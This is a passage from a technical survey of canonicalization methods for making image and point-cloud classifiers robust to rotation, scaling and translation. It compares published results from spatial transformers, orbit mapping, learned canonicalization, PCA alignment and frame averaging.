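A *spatial transformer* is a small network that predicts an angle from the picture and turns the picture back by that angle before the classifier runs. It trains together with the classifier using only the class labels, without being given the correct angles.

This works as a canonicalization only if turning the input by α adds α to the predicted angle. Tai, Bailis and Valiant (2019), in *Equivariant Transformer Networks*, tested whether an ordinary network learns this from rotated digits. The network had not learned it after 10,000 training examples, and after 50,000 it had learned it only approximately and for a limited range of angles.

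Their *equivariant transformer* avoids the problem by redrawing the picture with each point's angle θ around the centre on the horizontal axis and its distance r from the centre on the vertical axis. Rotating the original picture by α adds α to every θ, which slides the redrawn picture sideways. A convolutional network's output shifts with its input, so the angle it predicts also changes by α. The transformer then uses this angle to turn the original picture back.

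Using the logarithm of the distance handles changes of size as well. In these *log-polar coordinates*, rotating by α and enlarging by a factor s has the effect

(θ, log r) → (θ + α, log r + log s),

because log(sr) = log r + log s. Both changes are now shifts, so a classifier can also work on the log-polar picture directly.

However, moving the object now distorts the log-polar picture unevenly instead of simply shifting it. If a picture moves one unit to the right, a point that was one unit above the centre turns by 45 degrees, while a point that was ten units above the centre turns by less than 6. Polar transformer networks, an earlier design that Tai and colleagues describe, deal with this by predicting a centre for each picture before changing the coordinates. A flat picture has only two coordinates, so no coordinate system can turn rotation, scaling and movement in two directions into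 shifts all at once.

Tai and colleagues tested log-polar inputs on 10,000 handwritten digits distorted by random rotation, scaling, shearing and perspective. An ordinary network misclassified 11.91% of the test digits, and the same network with log-polar inputs misclassified 6.55%. Training the ordinary network on eight differently distorted copies of each digit lowered its error to 6.93%, so changing the coordinates helped slightly more than training on eight times as many pictures. Adding equivariant transformers for shearing and perspective to the log-polar network lowered its error to 3.76%, and its error fell to 2.60% when it was also trained on eight copies of each digit.

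The advantage shrinks with more real training data. On photographed house numbers, an equivariant transformer lowered the error of a 10-layer network from 9.83% to 8.24% with 10,000 training pictures, but only from 2.96% to 2.70% with about 600,000. With 10,000 pictures, the spatial transformer lowered the error only to 9.80%.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The built-in remedy in the main comparison was pooling over rotated copies. (Gandikota and colleagues tested group convolutions only on handwritten digits.) The same network processes the picture at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and combines the four sets of features before the final classification. A quarter turn of the input therefore cannot change the result. This is also true of test-time averaging over the same four copies, but here the network also trains with the pooling in place. Pooling needs about four times the computation.

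The worst-case training in the table uses the hardest of ten random rotations of each picture.

| Method | Clean | Average | Worst-case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 93.98% | 40.06% | 1.31% |
| Augmentation | 85.54% | 75.99% | 44.71% |
| Worst-case training | 69.32% | 68.54% | 50.21% |
| Spatial transformer | 83.74% | 78.86% | 54.03% |
| Equivariant transformer | 84.39% | 80.30% | 64.08% |
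| Pooling | 93.56% | 66.46% | 20.22% |
| Orbit mapping | 87.99% | 84.12% | 68.60% |
| Pooling and orbit mapping | 91.94% | 88.77% | 76.26% |
| Pooling, orbit mapping and augmentation | 90.47% | 87.92% | 80.07% |

Worst-case training, which worked well for small tilts, did badly here. It lowered clean accuracy by almost 25 points, yet its worst-case accuracy was only 5.5 points higher than with plain augmentation. This is possibly because the hardest of ten angles from the full circle is rarely close to upright, so the network rarely trains on upright pictures. Adding the loss on the original picture to the training objective brought clean accuracy back to 91.15% but reduced worst-case accuracy to 17.15%. Yang and colleagues' penalty on disagreement between copies helped much less than it had for small tilts, raising worst-case accuracy only to 51.05%.

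Augmentation lowered clean accuracy by more than eight points, but much of this loss came from the way the experimenters applied it. When they rotated only some of the pictures in each training step and varied the interpolation method, clean accuracy was 92.42%, only 1.6 points below standard training, and worst-case accuracy rose slightly to 48.07%.

Orbit mapping lowered clean accuracy by six points. It gives all rotated versions of one picture the same orientation, but it can turn two different cars to different angles, so the classifier can no longer rely on cars being upright, even when every test photograph is. Pooling lowered clean accuracy by only 0.4 points, because the four copies of an upright photograph always include the upright one. Pooling alone does little for the angles between quarter turns, but orbit mapping handles those, so the two methods work well together. The best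 combination in the table had clean accuracy 3.5 points below that of standard training.

Worst-case training also takes nearly four times as long as the other methods. Gandikota and colleagues measured 72.1 seconds per pass through the CIFAR-10 training set, compared with 18.1 for standard training, 18.6 for orbit mapping and 18.9 for either transformer.

Orbit mapping works less well on a network trained without it. For the network trained on randomly rotated pictures, adding orbit mapping only at test time raised worst-case accuracy from 44.71% to 52.18% but lowered clean accuracy from 85.54% to 79.26%. Gandikota and colleagues suggest that clean accuracy fell because the network had not learned to handle pictures interpolated twice. Using orbit mapping during training as well avoided most of this loss.

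### Skin lesions and birds

The price of robustness depends on whether the pictures have a usual orientation.

| Method | Lesions, clean | Lesions, worst-case | Birds, clean | Birds, worst-case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 93.82% | 82.52% | 77.41% | 8.07% |
| Augmentation | 93.30% | 82.30% | 69.89% | 41.01% |
| Worst-case training | 92.28% | 85.04% | 64.54% | 42.82% |
| Equivariant transformer | 92.47% | 84.32% | 64.14% | 52.85% |
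| Pooling | 93.19% | 88.16% | 76.80% | 59.04% |
| Orbit mapping | 93.31% | 87.96% | 71.19% | 58.80% |
| Pooling and orbit mapping | 93.83% | 89.81% | 76.82% | 69.19% |
| Pooling, orbit mapping and augmentation | 93.68% | 89.30% | 74.78% | 67.78% |

On skin lesions, no remedy lowered clean accuracy by more than about 1.5 points. The test set contained 1,103 pictures, so one point is about 11 pictures and the smallest differences mean little. Standard training already made the network fairly robust to rotation, presumably because the training photographs showed lesions at all angles. Random flips during training added more orientations.

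Augmentation did not improve worst-case accuracy on lesions, but pooling and orbit mapping each improved it by more than five points. Training on pictures at every angle evidently did not make the network give the same answer for a lesion however it was turned. Pooling and orbit mapping act on each test picture directly, so they can help even when adding rotated training pictures does not.

The bird results look more like those for CIFAR-10. Training-based remedies and the equivariant transformer lowered clean accuracy by 7.5 to 13 points. Pooling with orbit mapping lowered it by only 0.6 points and had the best worst-case accuracy. Adding augmentation to that combination slightly lowered both clean and worst-case accuracy. Gandikota and colleagues do not report spatial transformer results for lesions or birds because they could not train one that did better than augmentation.

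### Why a provable method still fails at some angles

Orbit mapping would be exactly invariant for a continuous picture that extended in all directions. But its worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 19 points below its clean accuracy, for several reasons.

Interpolation blurs some edges, makes others jagged and changes the direction of the gradients, so the method may choose a slightly different angle for the rotated picture. Even if the angle is right, the method has to rotate the picture a second time, and the result still differs from the original.

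Borders cause another difference. Turning a square picture by 45 degrees pushes its corners out of the frame and leaves the frame's corners empty, and turning it back does not recover the lost content. Tai and colleagues report the same weakness in the equivariant transformer and recommend padding the picture so that nothing leaves the frame. *Robust Canonicalization through Bootstrapped Data Re-Alignment* (2025) instead sets everything outside a central circle to zero. This keeps the empty corners from revealing the angle of rotation, but the classifier loses whatever was in the original corners.

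Some pictures also have almost no average gradient. Around a bright disc in the middle of a dark picture, the gradient arrows all point inwards and cancel out, which leaves no direction to align. When the average arrow is short, a small error can change its direction a lot. An error of length 0.1 can turn an arrow of length 5 by about 1 degree at most, but an arrow of length 0.2 by up to 30 degrees.

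Gandikota and colleagues measured this instability by rotating CIFAR-10 pictures in one-degree steps and recording the orientation of each picture after orbit mapping. The standard deviation of this orientation was less than 4 degrees for over 44% of the pictures and less than 10 degrees for over 78%. The rest may have varied more because their average gradients were small. Estimating gradients from the differences between neighbouring pixels, instead of from the interpolated picture, made the orientation less stable.

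### How interpolation changes the result

The results above use *bilinear interpolation*, which sets each new pixel to a weighted mean of the four nearest old ones. *Nearest-neighbour interpolation* copies the closest old pixel, which leaves jagged edges. *Bicubic interpolation* fits a smoother surface to a larger neighbourhood. Gandikota and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 test with all three, and the table gives the worst-case accuracy for each.

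| Method | Nearest-neighbour | Bilinear | Bicubic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | 45.50% | 44.71% | 50.50% |
| Worst-case training | 36.95% | 50.21% | 49.73% |
| Equivariant transformer | 59.40% | 64.08% | 68.75% |
| Pooling | 3.14% | 20.22% | 27.88% |
| Orbit mapping | 34.57% | 68.60% | 74.49% |
| Orbit mapping and augmentation | 66.22% | 71.09% | 76.44% |
| Pooling, orbit mapping and augmentation | 74.51% | 80.07% | 83.76% |

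The choice of interpolation can reverse the ranking of orbit mapping and augmentation. Orbit mapping is 24 points more accurate than augmentation with bilinear interpolation, but 11 points less accurate with nearest-neighbour interpolation. For the same rotations, its accuracy differs by 40 points between the best and worst interpolation methods.

Part of this comes from a mismatch between training and testing. The augmented networks in the table trained on nearest-neighbour rotations, while worst-case training used bilinear ones. Each method does relatively well on the interpolation type it trained on. Adding augmentation to orbit mapping almost doubles its nearest-neighbour score, because the classifier learns to handle the jagged edges. Using a mixture of all three types in the best combination's augmentation raised its worst-case accuracy to 82.71% for bilinear and 84.26% for bicubic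 rotations but lowered it to 70.18% for nearest-neighbour ones.

Higher resolution does not remove the effect. On bird pictures 224 pixels wide instead of 32, Gandikota and colleagues measured a worst-case accuracy for orbit mapping of 40.63% with nearest-neighbour interpolation and 58.80% with bilinear.

A camera that photographs a tilted object samples the scene once, without interpolating an existing grid of pixels. Gandikota and colleagues therefore point out that these artefacts are more common in artificial tests than in photographs of physically rotated objects. The worst-case scores may underestimate how well the methods would work on such photographs, but testing this would require photographing the same objects at many angles.

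### Learning a standard orientation

Orbit mapping chooses a picture's standard orientation using a prewritten rule that ignores what the picture shows. In *Equivariance with Learned Canonicalization Functions*, Kaba, Mondal and colleagues (2022) instead trained a small network to choose the standard orientation that works best for the classifier.

Write c(x) for the rotation that this network assigns to a picture x. The classifier f receives the picture with that rotation undone, so the whole system computes

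f( c(x)⁻¹x ).

The small network has to satisfy c(gx) = g c(x), meaning that its chosen rotation turns with the picture. Then

c(gx)⁻¹gx = c(x)⁻¹g⁻¹gx = c(x)⁻¹x,

and the classifier receives the same input before and after the turn. Kaba and colleagues built the small network from three layers of group convolutions. It gives each of 4 or 64 evenly spaced rotations a score, and the system uses the rotation with the best score. The classifier itself can be any ordinary network.

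They tested the method on rotated MNIST.

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 4.90% |
| Ordinary network with additional random rotations | 3.30% |
| Fixed rule, aligning the digit's main axis | 3.35% |
| Canonicalization by an untrained small network | 3.91% |
| Learned canonicalization, 4 rotations | 2.41% |
| Learned canonicalization, 64 rotations | 1.99% |
| Group convolutions throughout, 4 rotations | 2.28% |
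| Group convolutions throughout, 64 rotations | 2.28% |

Learned canonicalization was about as accurate as group convolutions with 4 rotations and more accurate with 64. Its running time stays roughly constant as rotations are added, because only the small network has to handle the extra ones, whereas a network made entirely of group convolutions becomes slower.

The gain could also have come from an effect like data augmentation. Early in training, the small canonicalization network chooses orientations almost at random, so the classifier trains on randomly turned digits. To test this, Kaba and colleagues kept a trained canonicalization network fixed and trained a new classifier behind it from scratch. Its error was 2.05%, well below the 3.30% with augmentation, so most of the benefit came from the chosen orientations.

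Kaba and colleagues mention two limitations. The chosen rotation is not guaranteed to change smoothly with the picture. Some pictures, such as certain astronomical and biological images, also have no meaningful standard orientation. The skin lesions above may be an example, although orbit mapping worked well on them because it needs only a consistent gradient.

### Adapting pretrained networks

A network pretrained on ordinary photographs works best on upright pictures. Mondal, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023) found in *Equivariant Adaptation of Large Pretrained Models* that learned canonicalization does not reliably turn pictures upright. When they trained it on CIFAR-10 using the class labels alone, the orientations it chose for the test pictures were spread evenly around the full circle.

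They solved this by treating every training photograph as already upright. If the small network assigns probability p to "no turn needed" for a training picture, they added −log p to the loss. This term is zero when the network is certain the picture is upright and grows as it becomes less certain.

They fine-tuned ResNet50 and a vision transformer, both pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives the results for ResNet50, with average accuracy over eight rotations 45 degrees apart.

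| Fine-tuning method | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 average | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small tilts only | 96.97% | 57.77% | 85.84% | 44.86% |
| Augmentation, all angles | 94.91% | 90.11% | 80.21% | 74.12% |
| Augmentation, the eight test angles | 95.76% | 94.36% | 83.00% | 79.72% |
| Learned canonicalization | 93.29% | 92.96% | 78.50% | 77.52% |
| Learned canonicalization, upright penalty | 96.19% | 95.31% | 83.44% | 82.09% |

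Training with the upright penalty recovered most of the lost clean accuracy. Augmentation with the eight test angles came within one point of this method on rotated CIFAR-10 pictures, but the gap was 2.4 points on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes. Mondal and colleagues did not measure worst-case accuracy, and eight angles are a much easier test than 360. They tried to extend the method to arbitrary angles, but the network was hard to train, so their guarantee for photographs covers only a fixed set of rotations.

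The method adds little computation to a large model. Mondal and colleagues applied it to SAM, a model with 641 million weights that outlines objects in pictures, and trained only the canonicalization network. Running time increased by 7.3%. Averaged over quarter turns, SAM's score for outline quality rose from 58.78 to 62.13, while its score on upright pictures fell only from 62.34 to 62.13. Mask R-CNN, a smaller model, improved much more on rotated pictures, from 27.67 to 44.50, because it was far less robust to begin with.

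*Improved Canonicalization for Model Agnostic Equivariance* (2024) describes a later version of the method that does not need group convolutions in the small network. An ordinary network processes all rotated copies of the picture in parallel, and the method selects the rotation whose output best matches a fixed reference vector. A quarter turn of the input only reorders the copies, so the network can have any architecture.

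### Canonicalization without training

Large pretrained models can also help identify the most typical-looking version of a picture. Singhal, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception*, generate several versions of a picture, score each one, and pass the version with the best score to the classifier. The score combines a part from CLIP, which favours pictures that clearly match one of the possible class names, with a part from Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The second part measures how well Stable Diffusion predicts noise added to the picture. Its predictions are better for typical pictures.

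They tested this on ImageNet with eight rotations. The last column shows what each classifier could achieve if it knew the correct angle.

| Classifier | Upright, no remedy | Upright, with remedy | Rotated, no remedy | Rotated, with remedy | Rotated, known angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 73.3% | 64.4% | 49.0% | 62.4% | 70.8% |
| Vision transformer | 79.4% | 72.7% | 58.8% | 71.2% | 77.4% |
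| CLIP | 77.1% | 75.2% | 67.0% | 73.9% | 75.3% |

The remedy helps on rotated pictures but sometimes wrongly turns upright ones. ResNet50 gains 13.4 points on pictures at a random one of the eight angles and loses 8.9 on upright pictures, so the remedy helps overall only if more than about 40% of pictures arrive at random angles. For CLIP, the threshold is about 22%.

CLIP without any remedy was also more accurate on rotated pictures than ResNet50 with the remedy. Someone who can run CLIP on eight copies of each picture might do better to use CLIP as the classifier. The method makes more sense when the second model does something that CLIP cannot, such as outlining objects. With SAM, which outlines objects, the method matched Mondal and colleagues' trained canonicalizer, and both scored 65.9.

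On ImageNet, Singhal and colleagues' method beat Mondal and colleagues' canonicalizers by 3 to 11 points on rotated pictures. But those canonicalizers had been trained on other datasets, so this mainly shows that they transfer poorly. On the datasets they had been trained on, the advantage was 0.4 to 2.2 points. Singhal and colleagues also compared their method with augmentation in a small test, using a 32-layer network on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on rotated pictures was 72.0% with augmentation, 72.1% with their method and 73.2% with both.

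Scoring many versions of every picture takes a lot of computation, so Singhal and colleagues suggest doing it only when a picture looks rotated. In a preliminary test, comparing a picture's score with those of its two quarter turns distinguished upright pictures from rotated ones 95% of the time.

Lindner and colleagues generalise the scoring step. Software that detects *out-of-distribution* inputs, those unlike a network's training data, already scores how unusual a picture is. They propose using any such score and choosing the transformation that minimises it. This leaves the classifier unchanged and allows many more scores than the few that earlier methods used.

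*Zero-Shot Visual Generalization in Robot Manipulation* (2025) adapts Mondal and colleagues' canonicalization approach to pretrained policies that control robot arms, but only for a fixed set of rotations, because earlier methods had struggled with continuous ones.

A robot's camera usually views the table at a slant, so turning the objects on the table does not simply rotate the picture about its centre. Turning the picture back therefore leaves the scene misaligned. *SAVLA* (2026) uses a *homography*, a formula for how a flat surface looks from a different viewpoint, to warp the picture as if the tabletop had turned. The formula is exact only for points on the tabletop, so objects that rise above it still look somewhat different after the correction.

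## 3D shapes as point clouds: aligning the input and the limits of alignment

Rotating a digital photograph requires interpolation, so the guarantee for aligning pictures by their gradients does not hold in practice. A *point cloud* describes a 3D object as a list of points on its surface, each with three coordinates. Rotating it only changes the coordinates, which needs no interpolation and loses no information apart from rounding errors.

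The points in a point cloud have no natural order, so a network should give the same output whatever order they are listed in. PointNet, a widely used early design, passes every point through the same small network and then keeps the largest value of each feature over all the points. This makes it invariant to reordering but not to rotation, because the features depend on the coordinates. PointNet therefore includes spatial transformers, which learn to turn the input to a useful pose. It is usually tested on ModelNet40, a collection of about 12,300 computer models of objects in 40 categories, such as chairs and airplanes.

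### Aligning a shape by its main axes

The standard way to canonicalize a point cloud is principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the points spread out most. A triangle with corners (5, 7), (4, 1) and (6, 1) shows the steps in two dimensions:

1. Subtract the centre. The mean of the corners is (5, 3), so they become (0, 4), (−1, −2) and (1, −2).
2. Find the main axes. The squared coordinates add up to 24 vertically and 2 horizontally, so the first axis is vertical and the second is horizontal.
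3. Rotate the shape until its main axes lie along the coordinate axes. A clockwise quarter turn gives (4, 0), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1).
4. Fix the signs. The triangle fits the axes equally well after a half turn, as (−4, 0), (2, −1) and (2, 1). One possible rule is that the first point in the list must have a positive first coordinate, which selects the version with (4, 0).
5. Normalise the size. Dividing by the mean distance from the centre, 2.82, gives (1.42, 0), (−0.71, 0.35) and (−0.71, −0.35).

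For a tilted shape, the axes come from the covariance matrix C = Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ, where the xᵢ are the centred points. The spread along a direction v of length one is vᵀCv, and the main axes are the eigenvectors of C. If a rotation R turns the shape, C becomes RCRᵀ and each axis v becomes Rv. The coordinate of a point along its axis is then

(Rv) · (Rxᵢ) = v · xᵢ,

the same as before the rotation.

Gandikota and colleagues used these steps with PointNet, choosing the signs so that all three coordinates of the first point are positive. This rule depends on the order of the points, although PointNet does not. If the triangle's list began with (4, 1), the rule in step 4 would select the other version. Making all three coordinates positive can also turn a shape into its mirror image, because flipping a single axis is a reflection. *Robust Point Cloud Reinforcement Learning via PCA-Based Canonicalization*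 (2025) avoids mirroring by taking two signs from the data and choosing the third so that the result is a rotation.

### Rotation, size and position on ModelNet40

Gandikota and colleagues tested each shape at 256 rotations, combining 16 values for each of two angles. The table gives the mean of ten training runs.

| Training | Spatial transformers | Clean | Average | Worst-case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
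| Standard | Yes | 86.15% | 10.37% | 0.09% |
| Standard | No | 85.31% | 10.59% | 0.26% |
| Random rotations | Yes | 72.13% | 72.39% | 35.91% |
| Random rotations | No | 63.93% | 64.75% | 45.53% |
| Alignment | Yes | 74.12% | 74.12% | 74.12% |
| Alignment | No | 75.36% | 75.36% | 75.36% |

Augmentation lowered clean accuracy by 14 points with spatial transformers and by 21 without them, and the network still misclassified many shapes in at least one rotation. Alignment gave the same accuracy at every rotation. It also made the spatial transformers unnecessary, and removing them shrank the network from 41.8 to 9.8 megabytes.

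Alignment still lowered clean accuracy by 10 to 12 points. The ModelNet40 shapes already share an orientation, which the standard network can use but alignment discards.

To test changes in size, Gandikota and colleagues multiplied the coordinates by nine factors from 0.001 to 1,000. A factor of 1,000 can arise in practice when a file in millimetres is read as if it were in metres. All the networks in this table have spatial transformers.

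| Size factors in training | Size normalised | Clean | Average | Worst-case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.25 | No | 86.15% | 24.40% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 to 10 | No | 85.40% | 47.25% | 0.04% |
| 0.001 to 1,000 | No | 33.33% | 42.38% | 2.25% |
| 0.8 to 1.25 | Yes | 86.15% | 86.15% | 86.15% |

Augmentation failed on sizes outside its training range. Extending the range to cover every tested size did not help, because the resulting network classified only a third of the shapes correctly at their normal size. Dividing the point coordinates by their mean distance from the centre solved the problem with no loss of clean accuracy. Adding this step to a network trained without it worked almost as well, giving 85.59% accuracy at every size.

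The results for position were similar. When Gandikota and colleagues moved the shapes by up to 10 units along each axis, average accuracy was 10.96% for the standard network and 5.35% for one trained on shifts of up to 0.1 units. Worst-case accuracy was zero for both. Subtracting the shape's centre from every point removes the effect of position. A network trained with all the normalisation steps scored 77.52% under every tested rotation, shift and change of size.

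These shapes are complete, which makes alignment easier. A depth camera records only the side of an object that faces it, so the centre, the mean distance and the main axes depend on the viewpoint. *ConDor* (2022), which describes a learned method for partial shapes, reports that principal-component alignment was competitive only in some tests on complete shapes.

### Where the axes are ambiguous

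Three axes allow eight combinations of signs, of which four give rotations of the shape and four give rotations of its mirror image. Software that computes the axes returns one combination. *A general framework for rotation invariant point cloud analysis* (2024) notes that with PyTorch and NumPy, two common software libraries, the choice varies with the rotation of the input, so without a sign rule, two copies of one shape can end up in different poses. *ConDor* gives the example of an airplane flipped onto its back.

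A sign rule does not keep the alignment stable when two variances are nearly equal. Suppose a shape has a variance of 1.01 from left to right and 0.99 from front to back, so its main axis runs from left to right. Squeezing it by 1% from left to right and stretching it by 1% from front to back changes the variances to about 0.99 and 1.01. The main axis now runs from front to back, so the aligned shape turns by 90 degrees, although each point has moved by at most 1% of its distance from the centre.

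Smaller changes turn the axes part of the way. If the variances are a and b and the covariance between the two directions is c, the main axis turns by an angle θ that satisfies

tan 2θ = 2c / (a − b).

A covariance of 0.01 turns the main axis by 22.5 degrees when the variances are 1.01 and 0.99, but by only 0.2 degrees when they are 4 and 1. When the spreads along two principal axes are equal, every direction in their plane is an equally good axis. According to *ConDor*, the main axis of some chairs can run along either diagonal.

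Sanchez, Mihajlovic and colleagues (2026), in *LexiCan*, measured how often this happens with molecules, using principal-component alignment without a sign rule. They rotated and shifted 188,249 symmetric molecules at random and compared the aligned copies. For 99.9% of the molecules, the copies differed by more than 0.1 ångström, roughly a tenth of the length of a chemical bond. The alignment was also unstable, with perturbations of size 10⁻⁸ changing the aligned molecule by more than 0.1 in 17% of trials.

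Their own rule, LexiCan, uses the point farthest from the centre instead of variances. It places this point at the top, which leaves only the rotation about the vertical axis undecided. It then goes around this axis and records each point's label, distance from the axis, angle to the next point and height. Starting from a different point gives a different list, and LexiCan uses the list that comes first in dictionary order. The first point on that list fixes the rotation. If several points tie for farthest from the centre, LexiCan keeps only those with the rarest label, tries each one at the top and applies the same dictionary rule to the results.

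LexiCan gave matching results for every molecule in the test and takes about a millisecond for a cloud of 2,048 points. It also cut an ordinary transformer's mean error in predicting a property of randomly rotated molecules from 0.81 to 0.40. It did not jump in any of 64,000 trials with perturbations of 10⁻⁸, but with perturbations of 0.01 it jumped in 52% of trials, almost as often as principal-component alignment. When Sanchez and colleagues gradually twisted a hydrogen peroxide molecule through a symmetric shape, LexiCan jumped 24 times and principal-component alignment 3 times.

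### Why every alignment rule jumps somewhere

A better rule could not remove every jump. In *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization*, Dym, Lawrence and Siegel prove that, for n points in d dimensions listed in a fixed order, no continuous canonicalization exists for rotations and reflections if n > d ≥ 1, or for rotations alone if n ≥ d ≥ 2. Three points are therefore enough to make jumps unavoidable for rotations in space. With fewer points, continuous rules do exist. The paper left open whether one exists for unordered point clouds.

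The simplest case is a pair of numbers whose signs may both flip together, so that (1, 0) and (−1, 0) belong to one orbit and must have the same standard version. Suppose a continuous rule for choosing the standard version keeps (1, 0) as it is. As the pair moves gradually along a half circle from (1, 0) through (0, 1) to (−1, 0), the rule must either keep or flip it at every point. Switching from one to the other would make the result jump to the opposite side of the circle, so a continuous rule must keep the pair all the way to (−1, 0). But then (1, 0) and (−1, 0) have different standard versions, which is a contradiction.

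The proof for rotations in the plane uses the same kind of argument with spheres. Pairs of points whose squared distances from the centre have a fixed sum form a three-dimensional sphere, and their orbits form an ordinary two-dimensional sphere. On the ordinary sphere, the ratio of the two distances gives the latitude and the angle between the two points gives the longitude. A continuous rule would pick one standard pair from each orbit, which would place a copy of the ordinary sphere inside the larger one. Any such copy can shrink to a single point inside the larger sphere. Mapping each stage of the shrinking back to the orbits would shrink the ordinary sphere to a point within its own surface, which is impossible. For higher dimensions, Dym and colleagues show that a continuous rule in d dimensions would provide one in d − 1 dimensions, and so eventually in the plane.

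If the alignment rule is discontinuous, some continuous networks applied after it will give discontinuous outputs, but a particular network may have learned to give similar outputs on both sides of a jump. Dym and colleagues examined this in a learned canonicalization trained on ModelNet40. They constructed a cloud whose points all lie along one direction from the centre, which leaves the rotation about that line undetermined, and compared pairs of clouds very close to it. The aligned versions differed by 111% of their own size on average, compared with 0.002% near an ordinary random cloud. The final outputs differed by 4%, compared with 0.09% near the random cloud. The network applied after alignment therefore damped most of the instability, which the cloud had been designed to cause.

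### Averaging over several poses

One way to avoid choosing between ambiguous poses is to use all of them. *Deep Positional and Relational Feature Learning for Rotation-Invariant Point Cloud Analysis* (2020) lists all eight sign combinations of the main axes. Puny, Atzmon and colleagues (2021), in *Frame Averaging for Invariant and Equivariant Network Design*, turned this idea into a general method. They define a *frame* F(x), a small set of transformations that depends on the input, and average the network's outputs over it:

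mean over h in F(x) of f(h⁻¹x).

The frame must turn with the input, so that F(gx) contains gh for every h in F(x). The network then receives the same set of inputs as before the turn, because (gh)⁻¹gx = h⁻¹x. The frame from the main axes needs only eight runs of the network, or four if mirror images must remain distinct. *A Canonicalization Perspective on Invariant and Equivariant Learning* (2024) also argues for allowing several standard versions, because some kinds of input have no single standard version.

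Frame averaging solves the sign problem but not the problem of equal spreads. Puny and colleagues point out that their frame is undefined when spreads are exactly equal, and that this is rare. Nearly equal spreads are more common, and the shape with variances of 1.01 and 0.99 would still turn by 90 degrees in all its poses. Adding more poses does not fully solve this. Dym and colleagues prove that for rotations in the plane, no frame with a limited number of equally weighted poses can always preserve continuity.

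Their solution is a *weighted frame*, in which a pose loses its influence before it becomes ambiguous. In the plane, each point defines one pose, which places that point on the positive horizontal axis. The direction of a point near the centre is unstable, so the pose's weight depends on the point's distance from the centre. For example, the weight could rise linearly from 0 at a quarter of the largest distance to 1 at the largest distance. Two points at distances 2 and 1 then have weights of 1 and ⅓, or 75% and 25% of the total. If the second point moves inwards, its share falls smoothly to zero at distance 0.5, so its pose has no influence when the point passes through the centre and its direction reverses.

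In 3D, it takes two points to define a pose, one to set the first axis and one to fix the rotation about it. A cloud of 1,024 points has more than a million ordered pairs, so a program would have to use a sample of them, and the result would be approximate.

Dym and colleagues tested weighted frames only for reordering. They turned handwritten digits into shuffled lists of 100 points and trained an ordinary, order-sensitive network on them. Accuracy was 25.5% without sorting and 85.6% when they sorted the points from left to right, a rule whose output changes abruptly when two points swap places. Sorting along randomly chosen directions and averaging the outputs gave 74.2% with one direction, 85.9% with five and 88.7% with 25. Continuity therefore improved accuracy by about three points but took 25 times the computation.

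### Letting the classifier choose the pose

*Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* (Lin and Levie, 2025) chooses a pose based on the network as well as the input. For each class, the program searches for the rotation at which the network gives that class its highest score, then outputs the class with the largest of these scores. It also uses this search during training, so the network needs to recognise a chair only in the pose that scores highest.

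A small change in the shape can still make the selected pose jump, but the highest score changes only slightly. Suppose a shape scores 0.80 for "chair" in one pose and 0.79 in another, and a small change in the shape reverses the two. The program switches to the second pose, but the highest score is still 0.80. More generally, if a small change in the shape alters the score at every rotation by less than ε, it also alters the highest score by less than ε. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, which is about the aligned shape, not the highest score of a particular network.

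Lin and Levie tested the method on ModelNet40, using 9,843 shapes for training and 2,468 for testing, all randomly rotated. They used PointNet and DGCNN, a stronger network that also compares each point with its neighbours. The table includes figures they took from earlier papers.

| Method | PointNet | DGCNN |
|---|---|---|
| New random rotations throughout training | 74.7% | 88.6% |
| Training set enlarged with rotated copies | 75.8% | 89.0% |
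| Equivariant layers | 77.2% | 90.2% |
| Learned canonicalization | 79.7% | 90.0% |
| Adaptive canonicalization | 81.1% | 91.6% |

Adaptive canonicalization was the most accurate method with both networks, but it beat the next best method by only about 1.4 points. Replacing PointNet with DGCNN improved accuracy by 10 points or more with every method, so the choice of network mattered more than the choice of method. The test used random rotations and did not measure worst-case accuracy.

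The guarantee also depends on the search finding the best rotation. In practice, the program tries a limited number of random rotations and improves the best one with a few gradient steps, so the invariance is approximate. Lin and Levie acknowledge that the method needs a separate search for each class, or 40 searches per shape on ModelNet40. Their theory covers classification but not the prediction of quantities such as energies.

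### Distances instead of coordinates

Describing a shape by the distances between its points, as with the molecule earlier, removes the need to choose a pose. It also avoids jumps, because a small movement of the points changes the distances only slightly. But the description is much longer, since a cloud of 1,024 points has 3,072 coordinates and 523,776 distances.

A complete table of distances, with each entry labelled by its two points, preserves almost everything about the shape. For centred points, it determines every product

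xᵢ · xⱼ = ½ ( |xᵢ|² + |xⱼ|² − |xᵢ − xⱼ|² ),

and these products fix the cloud up to rotation and reflection. The table therefore cannot distinguish a left hand from a right one, and four points are enough to show this. Put one at the origin and the others at (1, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 3). Moving the last point to (0, 0, −3) gives the mirror image, and the six distances are 1, 2, 3, √5, √10 and √13 in both cases. No rotation turns one arrangement into the other with each point in its proper place.

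Adding a signed volume distinguishes a shape from its mirror image. If a, b and c are the arrows from the first point to the other three, the product a · (b × c) is 6 for the original and −6 for its mirror image, and rotation changes neither value. Some tasks work better without this information, and *Cloud-RAIN* (2023) deliberately makes a network invariant to reflections as well as rotations.

Without the labels, distances lose information about shape as well as handedness. For example, six points on a line at 0, 1, 4, 10, 12 and 17 have the same 15 distances as six points at 0, 1, 8, 11, 13 and 17, but the two arrangements are not mirror images.

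Networks may also make poor use of distances that contain the necessary information. Sanchez and colleagues trained SchNet, a distance-based network designed for molecules, on ModelNet40 with 512 points per shape. It reached 28.7% on randomly rotated shapes, and adding the raw coordinates to its input raised this only to 29.2%. When they first aligned the shapes with LexiCan, the version with coordinates reached 37.1%. All these scores are far below PointNet's, so they are weak evidence of how much a network better suited to 3D shapes would gain from aligned coordinates.

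## Forces between atoms: built-in symmetry against learned symmetry at scale

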